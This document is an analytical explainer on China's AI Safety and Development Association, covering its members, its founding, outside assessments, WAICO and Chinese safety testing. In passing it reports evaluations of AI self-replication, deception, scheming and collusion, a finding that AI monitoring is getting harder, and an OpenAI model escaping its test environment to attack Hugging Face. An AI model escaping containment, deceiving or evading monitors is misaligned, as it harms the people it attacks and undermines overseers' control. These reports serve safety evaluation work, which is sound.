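# How outside analysts judge the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA)

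## What is CnAISDA, and what did analysts first ask about it?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a coalition of eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks that work on artificial intelligence. Its founders presented it in Paris on 11 February 2025, alongside an international AI summit, as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The members keep their own staff and programmes, and one of them may run a safety test without the association's involvement. It therefore matters whether a piece of work carries the association's name or a member's.

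An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that works to reduce risks from AI, often by testing advanced models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at a summit the British government held at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the British institute would test new frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the time, before and after release, for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In a founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government gave the institute three jobs: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information between governments, companies and researchers. An evaluation here is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The institute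 was not a regulator and took no responsibility for release decisions.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes. It found that all three were technical government bodies that had a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, centred their work on evaluations, and had no regulatory powers.

China had no AI safety institute (AISI) in 2024, though several groups seem to have wanted to become one. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe new institutions in Beijing and Shanghai, websites that purported to represent a Chinese AISI, and months of rumour. In June 2024 Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network", which is separate from CnAISDA. Araujo and colleagues saw little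 government involvement in the network and could not tell whether participants would have done its listed projects anyway. In September 2024 Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with a different name, "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which is now CnAISDA's name in Chinese.

### The launch in Paris

The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research laboratory, and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance organised CnAISDA's launch, an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. The Tsinghua institute's dean, Xue Lan, advises China's State Council. According to the Tsinghua institute's own account, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), more than 60 experts took part, over 150 people registered on site and more than 140,000 watched online.

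Xue chaired the meeting and said the association would represent China in dialogue with AISIs around the world. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only Turing Award winner, spoke of growing safety research teams in China and of the need for international cooperation. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that powerful systems should have to meet safety standards before anyone deploys them. Other talks had little to do with safety in that sense. One speaker described uses of AI in Chinese farming, commerce and hospitals, and the organisers gave the day's theme as progress in AI technology and its application. Singer and colleagues give the event a different title, "Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development". A Chinese vice premier was in Paris for the summit, but the organisers' list of distinguished guests includes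 no minister.

The association's most visible advocate that week was Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Singer and colleagues did not find her name on the CnAISDA website. At a forum on 10 February, someone asked Fu why China had no AISI. According to the center's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), she replied that China had set up an equivalent "with government support", and had preferred a network to a single institute so that everyone could take part. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reports a shorter answer, that there were already lots of institutes.

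Fu (2025) made the same claim of equivalence to English-speaking readers in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, an op-ed for the South China Morning Post. Fu described two levels of Chinese concern about AI safety, problems with systems already in use and risks from future ones, then added geopolitical interference as a third. Much of the op-ed concerns American efforts to hold back Chinese technology. Fu also defended open-source models against Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist on the same panel, who thinks criminals could misuse them.

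### The eight members

Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) sorts the founding members into three types.

| Type | Member institutions |
|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | Tsinghua University; Peking University; Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| State-backed laboratories | Shanghai AI Lab; Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI); Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute |
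| Think tanks tied to the government | China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID); China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) |

Both think tanks sit under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT is an obvious choice because it tests models and drafts standards. CCID's inclusion is harder to explain. It serves industry associations, including the semiconductor association, and does some work for the military industry, but Singer and colleagues found little that connected it with AI. They guess that CCID may be there either to provide administrative support or to represent industrial development among members who mostly care about safety.

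Tsinghua is the centre of the group. The association's address and telephone number are at the university, and Yao, Xue and Fu are based there. Singer and colleagues suggest that these three could form part of a secretariat if the association ever created one. The membership has been stable. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (July 2026) describes CnAISDA as a "collaborative network" and lists the same eight names.

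### The founding initiative

At the launch CnAISDA shared a six-point initiative, which Singer and colleagues reprint in English and Chinese. In short, the founders propose:

1. a global framework for AI safety, with the United Nations as the central forum and AISIs sharing practice alongside it, able to curb the spread of dangerous models;
2. joint action against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised crime;
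3. scientific consensus on risks and red lines, "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, and more spending on safety research;
4. shared information on safety standards, regulation and research;
5. international research networks and expert panels to identify and assess risks;
6. help for developing countries with infrastructure, testing platforms and training in AI governance.

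The third point goes furthest. Catastrophic risk means the risk of very large harm from AI, such as help with making weapons or loss of human control over a system. A threshold would set in advance the level of danger at which somebody has to raise the alarm, but the initiative leaves open who would measure that level and where it would lie. The Chinese text has no word for "threshold" and asks only for early warning about systems that pose such risks. The fifth point is stronger in Chinese, where the expert group would carry out "testing and evaluation" rather than the "assessment" of the English version. The founders do not promise in either language that the association itself will test a model.

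### A name in two languages

The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts "safety" before "development", replaces "network" with "association", and drops "research". Singer and colleagues regard these choices as strategic. They suggest that safety may come first for foreign audiences and development for domestic ones, and that "association" may avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which China had not joined.

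That may be so, but the founders' usage was too inconsistent to prove it, and nobody seems to have settled the English name, at least in the first weeks. The Tsinghua institute's English report on the launch puts "Development" first in the headline and "Safety" first in the last paragraph. Fu also said "network" in English, and the BBC and the op-ed give Fu's two nouns in opposite orders.

The word *anquan* (安全) in CnAISDA's Chinese name means both "safety" and "security", as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains, and also appears in the Chinese terms for "national security" and "cybersecurity". The balance between development and *anquan* is one of Xi Jinping's core messages, so it is unsurprising that a Chinese body has both words in its name. CAICT published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, before today's AI safety community had taken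 shape. Singer and colleagues found that member institutions' *anquan* evaluations range from checks for output that harms China's national image to checks on whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals.

### The first assessments

DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, published its assessment on 6 February 2025, five days before the launch. Its analysts worked from a website, an event listing and a few mentions on Chinese social media. They found that the association was "effectively a consortium" of existing research institutions. The website was only in English, and many of its links were dead. It listed ten experts without giving their roles and did not name a director. Nothing clearly marked the association as a government office, although some members are under ministries and all are subject to state supervision. Two likely candidates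 were missing from the list of members: the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng leads, and a similarly named group in Shanghai.

Some of these gaps arose because analysts saw the website unfinished, a week before its owners meant it to be public. Others remained in June, when Singer and colleagues found no Chinese version of the site and no sign of dedicated staff or a separate budget. After the summit, Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose writer had attended side events in Paris, described CnAISDA as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. The writer suspected that the Chinese government had not yet decided on its approach, or preferred to leave things as they were.

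Concordia AI's assessment followed in April 2025. By then the association had claimed government backing and Chinese state media had covered it at length, but no official had publicly endorsed it. Concordia AI thought CnAISDA was trying to strengthen China's engagement with foreign AISIs, and left three questions open: CnAISDA's domestic mandate, its relationship with the Chinese government, and its capacity to test models. Later assessments are largely attempts to answer these questions.

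The question of domestic mandate is whether CnAISDA has any job inside China. The British institute set out to test models and inform policy at home. Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's main function was representation abroad, and they saw few signs that it had authority over Chinese developers. A body that only meets its foreign counterparts doesn't need such authority.

At the launch, the evidence of CnAISDA's tie to government came from its founders. Fu and the Tsinghua institute both wrote that it had government support, without naming a department. An official first confirmed the backing in July 2025, but "support" can mean anything from permission to a budget and instructions.

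Analysts can most easily talk past one another on whether CnAISDA can test models, because the answer depends on whether they count its members' work. CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI had all done substantial work on safety evaluations before they joined, though Singer and colleagues add that its quality and nature are sometimes unclear. At its launch, the association itself had not commissioned, pooled or published any evaluations.

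### The assessors and their ties

Much of the published analysis of CnAISDA comes from a few people. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, wrote its June 2025 paper with two researchers, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest. They drew on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language media and Communist Party documents, more evidence than any other early assessment used. Elmgren and Guest already knew the subject from IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that did similar work, and Guest also co-wrote the study of first-wave institutes. In October 2025, the three wrote *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* for AI Frontiers, based largely on the Carnegie paper. Points on which these texts agree should therefore be counted as one team's view.

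Concordia AI is even closer to the association. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile of Concordia AI's founder on a Singapore government site, describes the organisation as a Beijing-based social enterprise for AI safety and governance. According to an event listing, Luma's *AI Governance in Singapore*, Tse also advises the World AI Conference (WAIC), held each July in Shanghai, and is an expert member of China's AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) on that year's conference reports that Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab together wrote a framework for managing frontier AI risks. It also describes a July 2025 workshop on early warning and crisis coordination, which Concordia AI co-hosted with Carnegie, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres, Xue's and Fu's. The two main assessors, Carnegie and Concordia AI, have therefore co-hosted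 an event with people from the association they assess. The organisers also list Carnegie among the institutions at the Paris launch.

These ties give the assessors access and a reason to stay on good terms. They have not led to flattery, since Concordia AI raised the three doubts and the Carnegie paper is frank about the missing staff and money. But analysts who spend their time with the Chinese experts most worried about catastrophic risk may overrate those experts' influence in Beijing, which is a subtler and more likely bias. DigiChina is less exposed to that error because it worked only from public traces, but it also had far less information.

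## Is it a technical safety body or a diplomatic channel?

The Carnegie paper by Singer and colleagues treats CnAISDA mainly as a diplomatic channel. Its observations, such as CnAISDA's lack of staff, are stronger than its guesses about what Beijing wanted.

### The evidence for a diplomatic role

DigiChina found that CnAISDA described its role on its website as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with similar institutions around the world. An official list of side events at the Paris summit described the association as the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute.

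China also had a practical reason to want such a body. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as members. Some Chinese experts joined individual sessions, but DigiChina thought China itself was left out partly because it had no AI safety institute.

Singer and colleagues found no staff, budget or research teams belonging to CnAISDA, and they still saw no staff or budget when they wrote for AI Frontiers in October 2025. Public sources might miss a few administrators on Tsinghua's payroll, but a team that regularly tested frontier models would be harder to overlook because it would need engineers, computing power and cooperation from developers.

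### Inferences about Beijing's motives

Singer and colleagues infer that a coalition let the government avoid choosing among the groups that had hoped to become China's safety institute, and left it free to decide later who should test or regulate frontier models.

This is plausible, and it fits Fu Ying's account of why China chose a network. But the network left out two local safety institutes, in Beijing and Shanghai, which suggests that its members were selected, although Zeng Yi of the Beijing institute is one of the association's experts. China may also have chosen a coalition because ministries couldn't agree on a new agency or nobody wanted to pay for one. The founders also had examples to copy, since Canada, France and India had already assembled their institutes from existing organisations.

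The paper argues that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and only secondarily because it feared catastrophic risks. It describes the association as "a passport to important conversations" for party leaders. The evidence for this motive is indirect. Chinese rules on generative AI had dealt mostly with politically sensitive output, and the leadership's priority after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 was economic growth. A safety body that could speak abroad but had no power over Chinese companies would suit a government with those priorities, but it would also suit one that took the risks seriously and hadn't yet decided what to do about them.

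Their claim that CnAISDA shows China is newly willing to discuss frontier AI outside the United Nations is less convincing. China had already attended the 2023 Bletchley summit, which was not a UN meeting, and the association's founding initiative puts the UN at the centre of AI governance.

There seems to be no independent Chinese-language assessment of CnAISDA that could confirm or correct these guesses. Concordia AI is in Beijing but wrote its assessments in English. Information about the government's reasons therefore comes from the founders, who have an interest in the association's standing, and from analysts writing for foreign readers.

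### Why a body without staff might still matter

Singer and colleagues argue that CnAISDA gives foreigners a "clear docking point" even if it adds no new capacity. Without it, a foreign institute that wanted to compare tests for biological risks, for example, would have to work out which of several Chinese laboratories and think tanks to approach, and whether any of them could speak for the others.

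CnAISDA is useful as a contact point only if others use it, and analysts writing in AI Frontiers doubted that the United States would. They cited the Trump administration's preference for talking about AI's opportunities and the hawkish mood in both the US and China. In March 2025 the US government put one member laboratory, BAAI, on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but the analysts expected it to deter people. They saw better prospects with Britain, whose institute had approached Chinese organisations before, and Singapore, which had worked with BAAI on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

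They also think that the association's leading experts are sincerely worried about catastrophic risk, and the evidence for this is good. Andrew Yao told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan chaired a science ministry advisory body that published ethical norms in 2021 requiring AI to stay under human control. Zeng signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. All of this predates CnAISDA, and Yao and Xue made their case at home as well as abroad, so they are unlikely to have been performing for foreigners. But we can infer little from their sincerity about the officials who approved the association.

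The authors expected CnAISDA to matter mostly by raising the standing of these people and their institutions. They cite a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 as a possible sign of these experts' influence. According to the official summary, the party's leaders discussed "unprecedented risks and challenges" and systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The session is weak evidence for the influence of CnAISDA's experts in particular, because Concordia AI identifies the scholar who briefed the Politburo as Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which does not belong to the association. It does show that catastrophic risk was not a forbidden or eccentric subject in Beijing. The authors suggest that CnAISDA could prepare the way for an organisation that monitors frontier models, if the leadership later wants one.

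### The supervision system that observers expected

In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that set the party's economic and social programme for the next five years, called for an "AI safety supervision system". Many observers took this as a hint that China would create an institute to test frontier models. Singer's team wrote in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA, the body that emerged, was "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

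The contrast describes CnAISDA well, but the plenum had not promised an institute. It listed the goal of a supervision system alongside public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, and did not specify which AI risks the system would cover. The official explanation of the decision mentioned employment, privacy and international relations. A senior official in Jiangsu province did call for research on "frontier safety technology" in a follow-up article for the *People's Daily*, so the broader reading had some basis. Still, a supervision system could just as easily mean more work for existing regulators.

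In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversaw a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the framework is a technical document rather than a law, and that it sets out more than 30 measures for building, deploying and using AI. Engineers from the national computer emergency centre, research institutes and companies drafted it under the regulator's guidance. Some CnAISDA members may have contributed, but the drafting was not done through the association.

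### More favourable readings

Some analysts describe CnAISDA in grander terms. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, calls it "China's own AI safety institute". The paper gives the founding date as June 2025, but the association launched that February. MIRI may have confused the founding date with that of the Carnegie paper, which came out in June and which MIRI cites for the names of the association's leaders.

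The memo's purpose matters more than its date. MIRI compiled statements by Chinese leaders and scientists to show that China wants to coordinate on AI, and CnAISDA is one item among many. Its existence and its experts' warnings support that case. But MIRI doesn't discuss the missing staff and budget, so a reader could easily conclude that China has a counterpart to the British institute's testing teams.

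In an August 2025 note that shares two authors with the Carnegie paper, IAPS called CnAISDA China's "official" counterpart to the safety institutes. The Carnegie paper had called it "self-described". An official had confirmed the government's support in between, so the stronger label is understandable, but it describes the association's status and adds nothing about its capacity.

Paul Triolo of the Asia Society disagrees with the sceptics. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, he suggests that foreign observers may have been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. He thinks Beijing spreads the work over laboratories, governance institutes, standards bodies and model evaluators, as it has done with semiconductors and biotechnology, and that CnAISDA is one part of this arrangement. Shanghai AI Lab builds many of the tools for testing models, while groups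 in Beijing work out which risks to test for and how to govern them.

Triolo's examples show that China does technical safety work even though CnAISDA's offices are empty. However, several of those examples are not CnAISDA members, including Zeng's Beijing institute and TC260, the national standards committee behind the regulator's framework, so China's wider safety community can grow without CnAISDA gaining anything. Triolo also saw little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab could demand access to other developers' models before release. The lab builds its own models too, which makes it an awkward judge of competitors. A foreign institute may find competent evaluators among CnAISDA's members, but neither the association nor its members seem able to make a Chinese company submit to a test.

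Another contributor to the same collection, Alvin Wang Graylin, came back from Shanghai with a less favorable impression. Contacts close to Chinese regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Companies gave little priority to the risk of losing control over AI, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

### What the government has confirmed

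If CnAISDA is mainly a representative, foreigners need to know whom it represents. The founders did not say which government department supported them. Singer and colleagues thought it might have been the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's main economic planning body, though they noted that the internet regulator, the science ministry and the industry ministry had shaped most of China's AI rules.

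In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who directs the NDRC's Center for Innovation-Driven Development, said at CnAISDA's session at the World AI Conference that several institutions had established the association "with the support of the government". Concordia AI described this as the first public confirmation by an official.

Huo's statement makes it much less likely that the founders acted on their own and exaggerated their backing, but otherwise it adds little to Fu's claim. In Concordia AI's report, Huo does not name the department that gave the support. Huo heads one centre, not the whole commission, and was speaking at the association's own event. Having an NDRC speaker fits the guess published by Carnegie, but it doesn't show that the NDRC is the sponsor, any more than having Shanghai's executive vice mayor open the same session shows that the city is. In October, Singer's team still considered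 the relationship ambiguous.

Knowing which agency sponsors CnAISDA would help foreigners judge its prospects. The internet regulator or the industry ministry might eventually help it gain access to companies' models, whereas an economic planning agency might prefer safety work that does not slow development. It is also unclear whether the government funds CnAISDA, approves its positions or feels bound by anything it agrees abroad. A foreign institute could have a useful scientific discussion with CnAISDA without knowing this, but would be unwise to treat the outcome as a Chinese commitment.

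### The arrival of WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation at the same conference in July 2025. Two months later, in the article on the regulator's framework, Geopolitechs predicted that this organisation was "set to replace" CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. The internet regulator would handle domestic rules, and the new organisation would represent China and its allies abroad, including at the UN.

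The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) followed on 16 July 2026. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists eight more countries that joined soon afterwards. The treaty, which the international law professor Magliveras (2026) examines article by article, creates a very different kind of body from CnAISDA.

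| | CnAISDA | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Coalition of Chinese institutions, with no clear status as a government office | Intergovernmental organisation under a treaty |
| Members | Eight universities, laboratories and think tanks | 29 founding states, including China, and eight later signatories |
| Decisions | No known executive body | Council of member states, by consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds majority |
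| Staff and money | No dedicated staff or budget found | Secretariat; annual state contributions, approved donations and project income |
| Main agenda | Safety dialogue, including catastrophic risk | Access to AI, training, industrial cooperation, shared rules and standards |

Much of this has not yet been put into practice. The treaty takes effect after three ratifications, and Magliveras warns that WAICO could start work with three members, two of which would make a quorum. It could therefore exist legally well before it has much influence.

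Safety is a modest part of WAICO's remit. The last of the treaty's four purposes is to address AI's risks and promote safe and trustworthy AI, and the organisation will cover only civilian uses. Its functions include matching supply with demand among members, building skills and coordinating technical standards, but not testing frontier models. SESEC reports three work priorities: capacity building, practical cooperation between industries, and support for the UN.

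Outside experts mostly read the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) the same way. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová calls it a container for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. Graylin likewise sees an infrastructure and training initiative for developing countries. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, also writing for CEIAS, takes WAICO's influence on norms more seriously, because an organisation that trains officials and sets standards can gradually make China's state-centred approach look normal. But he is worried about human rights and control of information rather than catastrophic risk.

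Participants in a Brookings dialogue were harsher, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). They thought WAICO was more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments. They also complained that it had few African participants, although ten of its 29 founders are African states.

Geopolitechs was right about WAICO's rank. WAICO is a treaty organisation that the foreign minister signed for and Xi Jinping promoted in a keynote speech, so it is plainly a bigger diplomatic project than a university-based network. WAICO also fits the wider shift that *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) had described two months earlier, from infrastructure and technical standards towards remaking the norms and institutions of AI governance.

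WAICO has not replaced CnAISDA, despite the prediction that it would, and its membership helps explain why. Of the ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, only Kenya signed the WAICO treaty, so Chinese experts who want to discuss safety tests with the British, Japanese, Singaporean or American institutes need another channel. CnAISDA was still active at the 2026 conference, where Triolo saw it and its members in workshops and international discussions. Fu's research centre, Tsinghua CISS, has welcomed WAICO for giving developing countries a stronger voice, which suggests that people close to CnAISDA do not see WAICO as a rival.

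*Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed to hold their own dialogue on AI after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, so CnAISDA is not the obvious route to Washington either. The two governments can negotiate in that dialogue, and developing countries can seek technology and training through WAICO. CnAISDA's remaining role is contact with foreign safety institutes and scientists, which is useful but much narrower than being China's main diplomatic channel on AI.

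## How does it compare with safety institutes elsewhere?

In form, CnAISDA is closest to the safety institutes of Canada, France and India, which are networks of existing organisations. The British and American institutes, by contrast, are government bodies that test models with their own staff.

Britain renamed its safety institute the AI Security Institute about a year after founding it. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which kept many of the institute's core functions.

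| | CnAISDA | Britain: AI Security Institute | United States: CAISI | Canada, France and India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Coalition of institutions; no clear status as a government office | Directorate of the science and technology department | Government body under the Department of Commerce | Networks of existing organisations with a government mandate |
| Staff | None of its own found | Over 100 in June 2025 | Own staff; no current figure found | Largely those of the participating organisations |
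| Budget | None found | £50 million a year in June 2025; a further £120 million in October 2026 | No current figure found | No single comparable figure |
| Model testing | None under its own name | Yes | Yes, including biological and cyber abilities | Depends on the participating organisations |
| Access to unreleased models | None known | Yes, if developers agree | US agencies review new models; CAISI's share unclear | Unclear |
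| Focus on catastrophic risk | Strong in its founding initiative | Strong since 2023 | Tests for it, though the government now stresses opportunity | Little in the French and Indian announcements |

### British and American testing

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues put the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute at £50 million and its full-time staff at over 100. The government committed an additional £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury gave no annual total or headcount, so the two sums can't be added, but the government evidently wants the institute to grow. The institute also funds outside research, with more than £15 million in grants.

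Britain's AI Security Institute can also examine some models before their public release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on such tests. Developers often use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning, and the institute found that several properties that make this possible are weakening.

The British institute's access to models depends on developers' goodwill, however. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share them. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had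 declined to submit a model. The institute regained access after 17 days. Even a rich and skilled institute can therefore lose access to new models when a foreign government asks developers to withhold them.

The same episode suggests that the US government cared enough about testing to want to do the first review. A year earlier, in 2025, Singer and colleagues were unsure about CAISI's future because its founding director had left. Cavanaugh and Camilleri do not name the agencies that did the reviews, so CAISI's share of the work is unclear.

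Foreign institutes can test many Chinese models without CnAISDA's help, because Chinese developers often publish their models' weights (trained parameters) for anyone to download. The AI Security Institute has tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro this way. It found that their cyber abilities roughly matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. A Chinese partner would be more useful for providing what can't be downloaded, such as unreleased models or a developer's account of its own safeguards.

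### New in form, old in its concerns

According to Singer and colleagues, CnAISDA brings existing institutions together, as Canada, France and India had done, but shares the earliest institutes' attention to catastrophic risk. That concern had faded as more countries set up institutes. When France and India announced theirs in January 2025, neither discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be difficult to control. A month later, CnAISDA's founders were calling for early warning about systems that could threaten humanity's existence.

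This comparison is helpful, but both halves need qualifying. The Canadian, French and Indian governments each gave their networks a mandate, whereas CnAISDA's founders announced it themselves, and no one has published a mandate from the Chinese government. Britain and the United States act on their concern about catastrophic risk by testing models, while CnAISDA has mostly expressed its concern in a document and in speeches by its experts. "Attention" describes this accurately, but "focus", which the paper also uses, slightly overstates it.

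Whether CnAISDA counts as a safety institute depends on the definition. The 2024 study of first-wave institutes described them as technical government bodies that focus on evaluations, which CnAISDA plainly is not. Singer and colleagues include any national or regional institution with the job of reducing AI risk, so their definition covers CnAISDA and the other networks.

Politics probably does more than CnAISDA's loose form to keep China out of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. DigiChina lists France among the network's ten founding members in November 2024, two months before France announced its own institute. This weakens DigiChina's suggestion that China missed the first meeting partly because it had no institute.

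### What CAICT tests

CAICT runs the most regular tests of any member. It launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024, ten months before CnAISDA appeared, and brings in companies through the AI Industry Alliance. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, describes this year's round, in which companies register their models, CAICT tests them in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises results. Besides language models, the tests cover smartphones with AI features and the platforms on which developers build models.

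In July 2025 CAICT published safety tests of 15 coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". These unflattering results suggest that the tests are more than a formality. But CAICT anonymises most of what it reports, so outsiders often can't tell whose model did badly or whether the developer fixed it.

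Many of the dangers CAICT tests for also differ from the British institute's main concerns. One joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group had more to do with Chinese censorship than with those concerns. In it, CAICT found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and called this a "new type of content security risk". Another test, of a kind that would be familiar to the British institute, found that a Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it.

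### Shanghai AI Lab's framework and the 18-model test

Shanghai AI Lab comes closer to British practice. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers of general-purpose models. For each danger, the framework sets a yellow line that gives early warning and a red line that marks an intolerable outcome. Developers may release a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring. If a model falls between the two lines, they should add safeguards and control its release, and if it crosses the red line, they should suspend development or deployment. The placement of the lines depends on where people will use a model, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make that harm possible.

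CnAISDA's founding initiative had called for early warning thresholds without specifying them, so a member went much further here than the association had.

A companion report by Shanghai AI Lab (2025), *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, applied these lines to 18 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The testers first measured general abilities such as coding and mathematics, then set tasks that stood in for particular dangers. In one, a model had to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. Others tested whether models could correct errors in biological laboratory protocols, or copy themselves to another machine without human supervision. Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests.

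| Danger | Result for the 18 models |
|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | All below the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All below the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical harm | Most possibly yellow |
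| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line, though newer models tended to get worse safety scores on cyber attacks, persuasion and collusion. The biological and chemical result is tentative, since the testers said only that they could not rule out the yellow zone. The cyber result is out of date, because in 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Paul Triolo notes in the collection by Graylin and colleagues.

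All 18 models were already available, and the eight Chinese ones were open models, so the lab needed no Chinese company's cooperation to test them. The lab avoided judging its own work, but only because it left its InternLM models out of the comparison.

In AI Frontiers, Singer's team called the framework and tests a significant step forward for China but judged American and British work far more mature. They also cited Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who saw Chinese and Western evaluators converging on the same risks and methods. The lab's use of Inspect, the British institute's testing software, is good evidence that methods spread between countries. But anyone can use Inspect for free, so this doesn't show that CnAISDA or any other diplomatic channel helped.

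The lab followed up in February 2026 with *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, in which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models on five of the original seven dangers, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical harm. They included two closed Chinese models, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen3-max, but again no unreleased models and none from InternLM. They found that flawed examples making up only 1–5% of the training data could make a model dishonest in unrelated areas. Of the remedies they tried, a new training method reduced other models' influence on a model's opinions by up to 62%, but reminding AI agents to act safely gave only superficial protection.

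### Why this is not CnAISDA's output

The details suggest that this work should not be credited to CnAISDA, although CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab are two of its eight members. CnAISDA had its own plenary on development and safety at the 2025 World AI Conference, but Concordia AI reports that the lab announced the framework at a different plenary, on scientific frontiers, which the lab had organised with a Shanghai district government and an academic alliance. Concordia AI, the framework's other author, is not a CnAISDA member.

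The ideas also predate the association. The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, proposed yellow and red lines for AI at the 2024 conference, seven months before CnAISDA's launch. Both the framework and CAICT's benchmark would probably exist without CnAISDA.

Other work comes entirely from outside CnAISDA's membership. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) gives guidance for models with downloadable weights. Its contributors come from Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, which is not a member though it grew out of Tsinghua research.

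China has people who can test advanced models, and a foreign institute could learn from them. CnAISDA may be able to introduce them. But it has no known control over what its members test or publish, so it could not promise a foreign partner that a particular evaluation would take place.

### Triolo's distributed network

Triolo would consider some of this comparison irrelevant, since he thinks Beijing is deliberately building a network of specialised bodies and that looking for a single institute "may have been the wrong" approach.

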